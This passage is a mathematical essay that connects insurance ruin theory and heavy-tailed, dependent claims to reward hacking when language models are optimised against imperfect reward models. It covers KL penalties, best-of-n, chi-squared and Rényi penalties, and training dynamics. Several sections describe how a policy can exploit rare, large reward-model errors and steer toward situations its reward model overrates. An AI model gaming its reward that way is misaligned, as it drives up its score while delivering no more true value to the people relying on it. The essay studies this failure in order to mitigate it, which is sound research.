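Ruin also depends on the highest level the loss reaches, whereas a task's score is usually its final total. The two coincide only if the policy can stop at the peak, and a language model that decides when to end its answer may come close to doing that. In Foss and colleagues' theorem, the steps also don't affect the background state, but an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. A policy that has learned which situations its reward model overrates can steer towards them and stay there. The long-run shares of time that determine C would then describe the policy before training rather than after it.

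## Does it matter how the proxy is optimised?

The threshold results apply to accepting any answer that scores above t. Developers more often use best-of-n, or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. All three methods raise the proxy score, but they reweight the base distribution differently, so an error that makes one method fail can have almost no effect on another.

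KL divergence lets us compare these methods. It is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new distribution. Accepting only the top one per cent of answers makes each of them 100 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two answers tie, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Neither figure depends on how large the scores are, but in training with a KL penalty, the size of the scores helps to determine how far the model moves.

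### The penalised optimum is an Esscher transform

Write π₀ for the base distribution and β for the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Let M_U(θ) be the average of exp(θU) under the base distribution, and suppose it is finite at θ = 1/β. Let π* be the base distribution with every answer reweighted by exp(U/β) and the total brought back to 1. Writing out the KL divergences shows that, for every π,

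E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·ln M_U(1/β) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second term is zero when π = π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this solution an exponential tilting of the base distribution. It is the actuary's Esscher transform with θ = 1/β, so halving β doubles the tilt. Actuaries tilt the distribution of claims to learn what ruined insurers have in common, and training a language model to the optimum applies the same formula to its answers.

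If M_U(1/β) is infinite, the objective has no optimum, because some distributions make it arbitrarily large. A score with a heavy upper tail therefore has no optimum at any β, just as heavy-tailed claims have no adjustment coefficient at any premium. With lighter tails, the insurer's premium and claims fix its tilt, whereas the developer can choose β.

### What the tilt does to value and error

If V and X are independent, the tilt acts on each of them separately, as it does on an insurer's claims. The average true value becomes

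E[V·exp(V/β)] / E[exp(V/β)],

and X doesn't appear in it. For a given β, a reward model with wild errors and one with mild errors therefore give the same average true value, as long as the optimum exists. This is quite unlike the threshold model, where the shape of the error decided whether V improved at all.

However, the error also contributes to the KL divergence, which is the sum of a part for V and a part for X when V and X are independent. In the table, V is standard normal, and the error is either standard normal or exponential with rate 1, so its variance is 1 in both cases.

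| β | Average V | KL from V | KL from normal error | KL from exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 2 (normal error only) | 2 | 2 | no optimum |

As β approaches 1, nearly all the divergence from the base distribution comes from larger exponential errors. If the developer fixes the total KL at 10 nats instead of fixing β, the average true value is 3.2 with normal errors and 0.92 with exponential errors. At 100 nats, the averages are 10 and 0.99. With exponential errors, the average true value cannot exceed 1, the same limit it approached as the threshold rose.

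Kwa and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 4 that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average V at the penalised optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. Exponential errors are a counterexample, because they are light-tailed but there is no optimum once β is 1 or less. For β below 1, keeping only the answers with X above t adds t nats of KL divergence and raises the average error from 1 to t + 1. The objective therefore rises by (1 − β)t, which grows without limit as t increases, while the true value of the answers is no better than before.

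The theorem can be corrected by requiring M_U to be finite at every tilt. The proof implicitly assumes this, because it uses the tilted distribution at every β. Normal errors meet the condition. Under this condition, the average V rises towards the top of its range as β falls, and because V has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

A real reward model has a highest possible score, so its penalised optimum always exists, but that optimum can still be bad if the maximum is very high. Suppose errors have the tail F̄(x) = x⁻² up to a cap of 1,000, and any larger error counts as exactly 1,000. One answer in a million then has an error of 1,000. With β = 10, the tilt multiplies the weight of these answers by exp(100), so they make up about 98 per cent of the optimised answers, while the mean of a standard normal V rises by only 0.1.

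### A small KL divergence doesn't rule out huge errors

When the score is heavy-tailed, a strict limit on KL divergence also fails where the KL penalty does. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are others with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

For a high level t, the construction raises the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c, and barely changes the probabilities of the other answers. This adds at least about c to the mean score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/F̄(t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

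The table compares errors with the tail x⁻² and exponential errors with rate 1.

| Change | x⁻² tail: rise in average error | x⁻² tail: KL (nats) | Exponential: rise in average error | Exponential: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 in 1 answer in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Errors above 1,000,000 in 1 answer in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors above 1,000,000 in 1 answer in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 | 100 | 100 |

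With an exponential error, each unit added to the average takes about one nat, however the developer arranges it. With the power law, the gain in the last row is ten times the gain in the first but takes about a fiftieth as many nats.

Theorem 2 shows that when tails are light, a limit on KL does limit the mean, and any gain in the mean shrinks to zero as KL does. For a standard normal quantity, a KL of d nats can raise the mean by at most √(2d), so 0.02 nats can raise it by at most 0.2.

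Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which add one token at a time and are scored only on the finished text. We can build a model from the reweighted distribution over finished answers by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, conditional on the text so far. The KL divergences of the model's token choices add up to the KL divergence for whole answers, so the model is as close to the base model as the reweighted distribution is.

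None of these three theorems assumes that V and X are independent. If V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, there are language models with a KL divergence from the base model close to zero and a very high average score, but no higher average true value than the base model.

Such models exist, but training need not find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both go to infinity, in which case V might still rise. They are more worried about setups that hold KL down. For example, if the developer rewards only a bounded function of the average score, raising the score further soon adds little to the objective. The best remaining way to improve the objective is then to reduce KL towards zero, which also moves V back towards its starting value.

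Many developers instead adjust β during training to keep KL near a target. For this case, Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. The model can raise its average score at constant KL by making the error larger and offsetting the added KL with lower quality or less frequent exploitation. Once the average score is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting the error less often would. They argue from incentives in a toy model and present this outcome as likely, but they don't prove it.

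### Best-of-n reads only the ranks

Best-of-n can't produce the models in the table above, because it applies the same selection to every answer it returns. If the probability of an error above x is about x⁻², an error above 1,000 turns up about once in a million draws. Best-of-n with a million draws has a KL divergence of 12.8 nats, more than 150 times the divergence needed to put such errors into one answer in 100.

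Gui and colleagues describe the result of best-of-n with a single formula. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of base answers that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average true value at rank u. The best of n answers has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its average true value is

A(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

This is a weighted average of Q, and the weights move towards the top rank as n grows. Only the order of the scores matters, so mapping them into the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing function would not affect best-of-n, although it would greatly change the penalised optimum.

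Squashing can also be used to deal with heavy tails in training. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function rules out the catastrophe they describe, but has side effects when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains and losses into account. Squashing also can't improve the top-ranked answers. As β falls, the penalised optimum for a squashed score concentrates on the highest-ranked answers, and if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed and V is bounded, the average true value of those answers is the prior mean. A moderate β can still give a higher average true value.

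The formula also gives the value of one more draw. A new answer matters only if it beats the current best. For any rank u, the chance that the current best lies below u and the new answer lies above u is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The value of the hundredth draw therefore depends mostly on whether Q is still rising around the 99th percentile.

Gui and colleagues use this to prove that A(n) has no more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer. If Q never falls, more draws never lower A(n). If Q rises to one peak and then falls, A(n) also has at most one peak, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where another draw doesn't raise A(n).

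A fault confined to the top fraction δ of proxy ranks has little effect on the average true value under best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in those ranks. Their averages can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The difference is therefore at most this probability times the range of V. If δ is one in 1,000, the probability is 1 per cent for n = 10, 10 per cent for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000.

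For example, the reward model from earlier made a power-law error once in 1,000 times. Its answers get worse only above a score of 4, which about one in 1,350 reaches. With n = 64, anything that goes wrong above that score can change the share of right answers by at most five percentage points. Gui and colleagues conclude that no pool of labelled answers can guarantee that best-of-n keeps improving beyond the size of the pool.

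This fits their simulations, in which Student's t errors with a tail index α from 2.5 to 6 had caused a downturn by n = 512, those with α = 30 had not, and α = 10 was borderline. The factor n^(−1/α), which determines how fast the advantage over random choice shrinks, falls to one half at n = 2^α. That is about 6 draws for α = 2.5, 64 for α = 6, 1,024 for α = 10 and about a billion for α = 30. A higher correlation between score and value delayed and weakened the downturn but did not remove it.

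Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim in their main theorem, that the average true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point in n for any bounded true value. This is false in general. A counterexample is Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. The average true value rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and then rises towards 1. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold under Gui and colleagues' condition that Q has a single peak.

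Khalaf and colleagues' practical proposals remain valid despite this. One of them, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of answers to one plus a Poisson random number. If scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the penalised optimum with the same average score. A developer can therefore approximate an exponential tilt of the ranks without any training.

Another option is to soften the choice among the n answers by picking each with probability proportional to exp(λU), where λ is adjustable. One test used 60,000 answers and a proxy that was misleading only in the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50 onwards, the best λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top answer, but finding that λ requires true values for a sample of answers.

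### Penalties that notice rare, large changes

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a few answers adds little to it. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of the ratio over the base distribution and subtracts 1. If the probability of an error above 1,000 rises from one in a million to one in 100, the ratio is 10,000 and chi-squared is about 100, while KL is only 0.08 nats. If the probability of an error above a million rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, chi-squared is still about 100, but KL is nearly zero.

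*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a chi-squared penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who assume only that U and V have a known correlation r under the base distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the average proxy score minus σ√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ is the score's standard deviation. This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true value. For an agent that takes many steps, χ² compares how often the new and old policies meet each situation and take each action in it.

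Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound of their own. If U and V both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution, then for every distribution π that uses only answers the base distribution can produce,

E_π[V] ≥ r·E_π[U] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[U]²).

To see why, we can split V into rU and a remainder uncorrelated with U. Optimising U may push the remainder down, and the second term is the most it can fall for a given χ². The argument requires finite variance, but not independence or any other condition on the tails.

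The bound is pessimistic because it has to cover every relationship between U and V with the same correlation, including those in which the top scores are badly wrong. If scores are normal and r = 0.8, it guarantees an average true value of 0.54 for best-of-4 and only 0.19 for best-of-16. For best-of-64 the bound is −1.2, which is too low to be useful, although the actual average would be about 1.9 if U and V were jointly normal. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise the bound, and in five simulated environments these policies had better worst-case true reward than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The developer still has to supply r.

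Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with a Rényi divergence. Let L be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The Rényi divergence of order k is

D_k = ln(E[Lᵏ])/(k − 1),

with the average taken over the base distribution. As k approaches 1 it becomes KL, and for k = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²). Higher orders give more weight to large ratios.

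If a developer caps D_k, the optimum drops every answer that scores below some threshold and reweights the rest by (U − threshold)^(1/(k−1)) instead of exp(U/β). For k = 2, the weight is proportional to the score's distance above the threshold. Only exponential weights keep V and X independent, so the shape of the error distribution now directly affects the average true value.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to scores whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant. The case θ = 2 includes normal scores, and θ below 1 allows heavy tails such as exp(−√t). Under this condition, the average proxy score can rise by at most roughly a constant times (D_k + constant)^(1/θ). The theorem doesn't cover power laws, but Hölder's inequality gives a cruder guarantee for them if the tail index is above k/(k − 1), which is 2 for k = 2 and about 1.1 for k = 10.

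They say this prevents catastrophic Goodhart, which seems too strong. The theorem limits how far the proxy score can rise, but catastrophic Goodhart concerns the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, a high cap still lets the optimum concentrate on very high scores, where V may be back at its prior mean.

A cap also does more than a penalty of fixed weight. Suppose scores have the tail t⁻² and we keep only those above t. The ratio L is then the same for every answer we keep, so the Rényi divergence is 2·ln t at every order. The average score is 2t, which outgrows any fixed multiple of ln t, so the penalised objective again has no maximum. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, √χ², avoids this problem when the variance is finite because it grows much faster than the Rényi divergence. For example, with the tail t⁻³, keeping scores above t makes √χ² about t^1.5, while the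 average score is only 1.5t.

Zhang and colleagues used the penalty in their experiments, with β = 1 throughout. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. To make the scores heavy-tailed, they raised each score's magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the KL penalty, the small reward model's score kept rising while the stronger model's rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. A second test, in which the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores highly, showed a similar difference between the two kinds of penalty.

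These results are encouraging, but the stronger reward model is itself a proxy. The comparison may also favour higher orders. A given policy's Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so the same β imposes a heavier penalty at order 10 than at order 1. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse.

### Training may never reach the optimum

The penalised optimum depends only on the base distribution, the scores and β. Training moves towards it in small steps, usually by policy gradient, which raises the probability of answers that score above the model's current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the path training takes in a simplified setting with one prompt, scores between −1 and 1, and exact gradients.

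In the simplest case, each answer has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. During training, the logit grows at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the current average score).

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 10 per cent, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.8. At first, training raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.16 and the best answer's at 0.018, so the mediocre answer's grows almost nine times as fast. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the error helps, because the mediocre answer's logit falls and the best answer's grows at about 0.02.

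Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer's initial probability p is small enough, training on the correct scores first concentrates on the mediocre answer and takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to leave it. With the mediocre answer marked down, training takes time at most on the order of 1/p. An answer that scores below the initial average generally gains no probability, so an error in how far below it scores hardly matters unless the answer is actually one of the best.

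Errors on sufficiently improbable answers also have almost no effect over a fixed training time, even with exact gradients. This gives some support to Kwa and colleagues' caveat, since their dangerous models depend on very rare answers with enormous scores. With the tail x⁻², errors above x have probability x⁻² and average size 2x, so their product, 2/x, falls as x grows. The most extreme errors therefore affect training least at the start, even though they could dominate the penalised objective. Shang and colleagues' bounded scores exclude such errors, so applying their growth rule here is an extrapolation. Their guarantee also weakens quickly, because the probability it allows for the wrongly scored answers shrinks exponentially with training time.

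In experiments with four language models and 13 reward models, they tested a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes among answers scoring below the model's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward (as judged by a separate reward model) better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. For some other pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly with half credit and failed without it.

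## What is known about sums of dependent claims?

Most of the ruin results so far assume that claims are independent, but real claims often aren't. One hailstorm can damage thousands of cars, and one court ruling can make every open injury claim more expensive. Dependence can make a large total more likely and can change whether it comes from one claim or many.

A Pareto claim with tail index 3 exceeds t with probability F̄(t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. If two such claims are independent, their sum exceeds a large t with probability about 2F̄(t), and when it does, one claim makes up nearly all of the sum. If the two claims are always identical, their sum exceeds t when each exceeds t/2, which has probability F̄(t/2) = 8F̄(t), and each claim makes up exactly half of the sum.

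For a general tail index α, identical claims give 2^α·F̄(t). Albrecher, Asmussen and Kortschak (2006) point out in *Tail Asymptotics for the Sum of Two Heavy-Tailed Dependent Risks* that identical claims are not always the worse case. If α is below 1, 2^α is less than 2, and two independent claims are more likely than identical ones to produce a huge total because they give two chances of a huge claim.

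### Copulas and tail dependence

A copula describes how claims depend on each other, separately from how large each one tends to be. Replace each claim by its rank, the probability that a claim from the same distribution is smaller. If C is the joint distribution function of the two ranks, then

P(Y₁ ≤ a, Y₂ ≤ b) = C(F₁(a), F₂(b)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the distribution functions of the two claims. C is the copula. By Sklar's theorem, which Yuen and Yin (2011) use in *Asymptotic results for tail probabilities of sums of dependent heavy-tailed random variables*, every joint distribution has this form, and C is unique if F₁ and F₂ are continuous. Independent claims have C(p, q) = pq, and identical claims have C(p, q) = min(p, q).

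Tail dependence is the chance that one claim is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever more extreme ranks:

κ = lim P(rank of Y₂ > q | rank of Y₁ > q) as q → 1.

The tail dependence coefficient is 0 for independent claims and 1 for identical ones. For a case in between, suppose two claims are identical with probability κ and independent otherwise. With tail index 3, their sum exceeds a large t with probability about (2(1 − κ) + 8κ)F̄(t). If κ is 0.1, this is 2.6F̄(t), and about 31 per cent of the extreme sums come from identical pairs.

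Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, also insure one another and hold similar investments, so the same heavy-tailed risks affect several of them at once. Geluk and de Vries (2006), in *Weighted sums of subexponential random variables and asymptotic dependence*, use this to explain why reinsurers' share prices can crash together.

Tail dependence is hard to estimate because it is a limit. Two normal quantities with correlation 0.5 have κ = 0, but when one is in its top one per cent, the other is too about 13 per cent of the time. At the top millionth, the figure is still nearly half a per cent. A statistician with a few thousand observations could easily conclude, mistakenly, that κ is positive.

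### When zero tail dependence is enough

For power-law tails, κ = 0 is enough to preserve the single big jump. Albrecher, Asmussen and Kortschak prove this by choosing a small fraction δ, such as 0.01. If the sum of two claims exceeds t, then either one claim exceeds (1 − δ)t or both exceed δt. With tail index 3, the first case has probability at most about 2.06F̄(t). The second has probability F̄(δt), which is a million times F̄(t), multiplied by the chance that the other claim also exceeds δt. The factor of a million stays fixed as t grows while that chance tends to zero, so the second case becomes negligible relative to the first. Since δ can be as small as we like, the probability that the sum exceeds t is asymptotically 2F̄(t).

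This argument fails for lognormal claims, because F̄(δt)/F̄(t) grows without limit. Albrecher, Asmussen and Kortschak construct pairs of lognormal claims in which, whenever both are large, one is a fixed multiple of the other, such as four times as large. The tail dependence is zero, because both claims exceed t only if the larger exceeds 4t, and a lognormal claim that exceeds a very high t hardly ever exceeds 4t. But the smaller claim always makes up a fifth of a large total, so the sum exceeds t when the larger claim exceeds 0.8t. The probability of this is about 2F̄(0.8t), which for standard lognormal claims is 5.7 times F̄(t) at t = 100 and 43 times F̄(t) at t = 1,000,000.

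There is a proof that a copula with κ = 0 and an unlimited ratio exists for every subexponential distribution in a class that includes the lognormal and the heavy-tailed Weibull. The tail of this Weibull falls like exp(−t^b), with b below 1.

However, the most common way of correlating lognormal claims preserves the single big jump. Søren Asmussen and Leonardo Rojas-Nandayapa proved that if the logarithms of the claims are jointly normal and every correlation between them is below 1, the sum has the same tail, in the limit, as if the claims were independent. If the logarithms have different variances, the claim whose logarithm has the largest variance dominates the tail. For example, if two claims both have a median of 1, one whose logarithm has standard deviation 1 is about 480 times as likely to exceed 100 as one whose logarithm has standard deviation 0.8.

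To see why correlation doesn't matter in the limit, we can split each claim's logarithm into a shared normal part and a separate one. The most likely way for the sum to exceed t is for the shared part to rise to about ρ·ln t and one separate part to supply the rest. One claim is then about t and the other about t^ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and t = 1,000,000, the second claim is only about 1,000.

But convergence to this limit can be very slow. With ρ = 0.9 and standard lognormal claims, the probability that the sum exceeds 100 is about eight times 2F̄(100), and the probability that it exceeds 10,000 is about fifty times 2F̄(10,000). When one claim is near t, the other is near t^0.9, which is negligible relative to t only when t is far above 10¹⁵. No insurer will see claims that large, so the theorem is of little practical use for strongly correlated lognormals.

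### How much dependence is harmless?

If the tails may be lighter than a power law, we need a stronger condition than κ = 0. Ko and Tang (2008), in *Sums of Dependent Nonnegative Random Variables with Subexponential Tails*, allow one claim's size to affect the other's, but only up to a fixed factor. For some constants M and t₀ and all large t,

P(Y₂ > t − s | Y₁ = s) ≤ M·P(Y₂ > t − s) for every s between t₀ and t.

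Learning that one claim has a particular large value multiplies the probability that the other makes up the rest of the total by at most M. If Y₁ is subexponential, and Y₂ is long-tailed with a tail no heavier than some multiple of Y₁'s, then P(Y₁ + Y₂ > t) ≈ F̄₁(t) + F̄₂(t), as for independent claims.

The proof compares dependent claims with independent ones. If the sum exceeds t although neither claim is close to t, both claims must be fairly large. The condition makes this event at most M times as likely as it would be for independent claims with the same distributions, and under independence its probability is negligible compared with F̄₁(t). The limit is the same even if M is a thousand, though t then has to be larger before the limit is accurate.

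One copula that meets the condition is the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula,

C(p, q) = pq(1 + 3r(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where r is the rank correlation and lies between −1/3 and 1/3. Even at r = 1/3, the joint density of the ranks is never more than twice its value under independence, so M = 2 is enough.

Strong negative dependence is also harmless here. Ko and Tang give the example Y₁Y₂ = 1, in which one claim can be large only if the other is tiny. Negative dependence can even produce a single big jump from light-tailed claims. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y₁ = −ln U and Y₂ = −ln(1 − U). Both are exponential with mean 1, but one is large only when the other is close to zero. Their sum exceeds 10 about 2.0001 times as often as either claim alone does, compared with eleven times for independent exponentials. Mitra and Resnick (2008), in *Aggregation of Risks and Asymptotic independence*,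 study sums of this kind without assuming that the claims are subexponential, as they would have to if the claims were independent.

With more than two claims, a condition on pairs may not be enough. Geluk and Tang (2009), in *Asymptotic tail probabilities of sums of dependent subexponential random variables*, therefore limit what any group of large claims can reveal about another claim. Yuen and Yin write the condition as

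P(Yᵢ > xᵢ | Yⱼ = xⱼ for every j in J) ≤ M·F̄ᵢ(xᵢ),

for every claim i, every group J of other claims, and all values above some t₀. If n claims meet this condition and have the same subexponential distribution, their sum exceeds a large t with probability about nF̄(t).

Checking only the joint density of all the ranks can also mislead. A referee gave Ko and Tang an example with three normal quantities, where the first two have correlation 1/3 with each other and −2/3 with the third. The joint density of all three ranks is bounded when all are high because of the negative correlations with the third quantity, but the joint density of the first two ranks is unbounded when both are high because those two are positively correlated.

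Each of these conditions is sufficient but not necessary. Lognormal claims with positively correlated logarithms violate Ko and Tang's condition for every M, yet obey the same rule in the limit. *Tail behavior of randomly weighted sums with interdependent summands* (2025) relaxes the assumptions further. It multiplies each claim by a random weight, such as a discount factor, and lets the weights depend on the claims.

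### Claims that share a condition

Claims are often dependent because something affects all of them, such as the weather or the price of car parts. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) assumes that claims are independent once we know the value of such a common factor G. It also assumes that the ratio of each claim's tail to a single subexponential tail, P(Yᵢ > t)/F̄(t), tends to a constant cᵢ, with at least one cᵢ positive.

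The remaining condition limits how much harm G can do. Let h(t) be a slowly growing function for which F̄(t − h(t))/F̄(t) tends to 1. Let B(t) be a set of values of G that expands to include all of them as t grows. Inside B(t), a large claim may be more likely than usual by a factor of at most r(t):

P(Yᵢ > t | G) ≤ r(t)·F̄(t).

As t grows, three quantities must tend to zero:

- P(G is outside B(h(t))) / F̄(t)
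- r(t)·F̄(h(t))
- r(t)·P(Z₁ + Z₂ > t and h(t) < Z₁ ≤ t − h(t)) / F̄(t), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent with tail F̄.

The first requirement makes the worst conditions much rarer than a large claim. The other two ensure that, under all other conditions, two fairly large claims are much less likely than one very large one. For any fixed number of claims, the probability that their sum exceeds t is then about the sum of the probabilities that each claim alone exceeds t.

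In one of their examples, each claim is the sum of a separate part and a part that all claims share. If the separate parts have tail index 3 and the shared part has tail index 4, the conditions hold, and the probability that two claims sum to more than t is about 2F̄(t) for large t. With tails of exactly t⁻³ and t⁻⁴, the shared part still causes about 7 per cent of sums above 100. If we swap the indices, a large shared part raises both claims together, and the probability becomes 8F̄(t), as for identical claims.

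The single big jump can also hold when claims share a random tail index. Suppose all claims have the tail (1 + t)^(−G), where G is uniform between 1 and 2. Even in the worst case, G = 1, a claim above a high t is very unlikely and two such claims are much less likely still, so a very large total most likely comes from one large claim.

The single-big-jump principle fails when very large claims are common under the worst conditions. Foss and Richards consider claims that share a random G, uniform between 0 and 1. Given G, the claims are independent and each exceeds t with probability exp(−t^G). If G is close enough to zero, t^G is close to 1 even for very large t, and more than a third of claims exceed t. Given that one claim exceeds a very high t, a second also exceeds it about 22 per cent of the time. The sum of two claims then exceeds t with probability about 1.78F̄(t), where F̄(t) is the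 overall probability that a single claim exceeds t. In one in eight of those cases, both claims exceed t.

### A floor on the probability of ruin

Sums of a fixed number of claims can give a misleading picture of ruin, because an insurer that stays in business keeps receiving claims under the same common factor. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, solve a model in which this matters a great deal. A rate Θ takes a random value at the start and keeps it forever. If Θ = θ, claims are independent and exponential with mean 1/θ. With λ claims a month on average and a monthly premium of c, the classical formula gives the probability of ruin for each θ:

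ψ_θ(u) = (λ/(θc))·exp(−(θ − λ/c)u) if θ > λ/c, and 1 otherwise.

The overall probability of ruin ψ(u) is the average of this over Θ. As the capital u grows, the part with Θ above λ/c shrinks to zero, but the rest doesn't change, so

ψ(u) → P(Θ ≤ λ/c).

With λ = 1 and c = 1.2, ruin is certain whenever Θ is at most 0.83, because claims then cost at least €1.2 million a month on average and use up the whole premium. The probability of ruin is therefore at least the probability that Θ is at most 0.83, however much capital the insurer has.

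If Θ has a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 2, each claim has the Pareto tail (1 + x/2)⁻³ and a mean of €1 million, the same as the earlier insurer's independent claims. The premium is also the same, so the two cases differ only in the dependence between claims.

| Capital (€ million) | Probability of ruin, independent claims | Probability of ruin, shared Θ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
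| 60 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 0.000059 | 0.23 |

Doubling the premium to €2.4 million a month lowers the floor from 23 per cent to 5.2 per cent, but no premium brings it to zero. In this model, claims have a heavy tail exactly when Θ can come arbitrarily close to zero, and then every premium is too low for some values of Θ. If Θ stays above some level higher than λ/c, the tail is light and the probability of ruin falls exponentially.

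A shared Θ also changes how ruin happens. With independent Pareto claims, an insurer with €600 million typically fails because of one claim of more than €1 billion. With a shared Θ, ruin comes from many claims under one bad value of Θ, even though each claim alone has a heavy tail. Half of the insurers that fail this way have average claims above about €1.7 million. An insurer with that average loses about €0.5 million a month, so its €600 million lasts roughly a hundred years, and its largest claim in that time is only about €13 million.

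This is easy to miss in data. Claims collected one each from many such insurers follow a Pareto distribution, while many claims from a single insurer look exponential, because Θ is fixed for each insurer. An analyst who has only one claim per insurer might buy protection against single huge claims, which would do almost nothing to prevent ruin.

### Why measures for pairs of claims miss the danger

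In the same example, two claims are only weakly related. Their Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent claims, is 1/7. Their tail dependence is 1/8, because both exceed x with probability (1 + x)⁻³, a single claim exceeds x with probability (1 + x/2)⁻³, and the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1/8 as x grows. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel print a different formula for the tail dependence, but their joint distribution gives 1/8.

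The sum of two claims exceeds a large t with probability about 4F̄(t), compared with 2F̄(t) for independent claims and 8F̄(t) for identical ones. Two exponential claims with the same rate are equally likely to split a given total in any proportion, so there is no single big jump. For ten claims the factor is 220, compared with 10 for independent claims and 1,000 for identical ones. Weak dependence between each pair therefore has a much larger effect when all the claims share a cause.

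The floor can exist even when tail dependence is zero. In another of their examples, each claim has the Weibull tail F̄(x) = exp(−a√x), and the mean claim is 1 if a = √2. Two such claims have κ = 0, but with λ = 1 and c = 1.2 the floor is 27 per cent, higher than in the Pareto example. The sum of two claims exceeds t with probability (1 + a√t/2)F̄(t), so the ratio of this probability to F̄(t) grows without limit even though tail dependence is zero.

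Adding independent claims reduces the correlation, but most of the floor remains. Suppose half the claims share Θ, as in the Pareto example, and the other half are independent exponential claims with mean €1 million. Kendall's tau for two randomly chosen claims falls to a quarter of its previous value, about 0.04, but the floor is still 17 per cent.

The number of claims can also have a common factor. If claim sizes are independent and exponential with mean €1 million, but the monthly claim rate is drawn at random once and then stays fixed, ruin is certain when that rate is at least 1.2. The probability of this is 30 per cent if the rate is exponentially distributed with mean 1.

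Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel note that the assumption of a shared factor is quite general. We can usually describe an infinite sequence of claims with a shared factor if their order carries no information, by a theorem of Hans Bühlmann that extends work by de Finetti. The fixed premium is a more questionable assumption. After a hundred claims, an insurer can estimate its average claim to within about 10 per cent and raise its premium if necessary. In 1972, Bühlmann used the same kind of model to study premiums that adjust to claims experience.

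### When bad conditions end

The floor exists because a bad value of Θ never changes. If conditions change over time, as in Foss and colleagues' modulated walks, even a few related claims in a row can make ruin much more likely.

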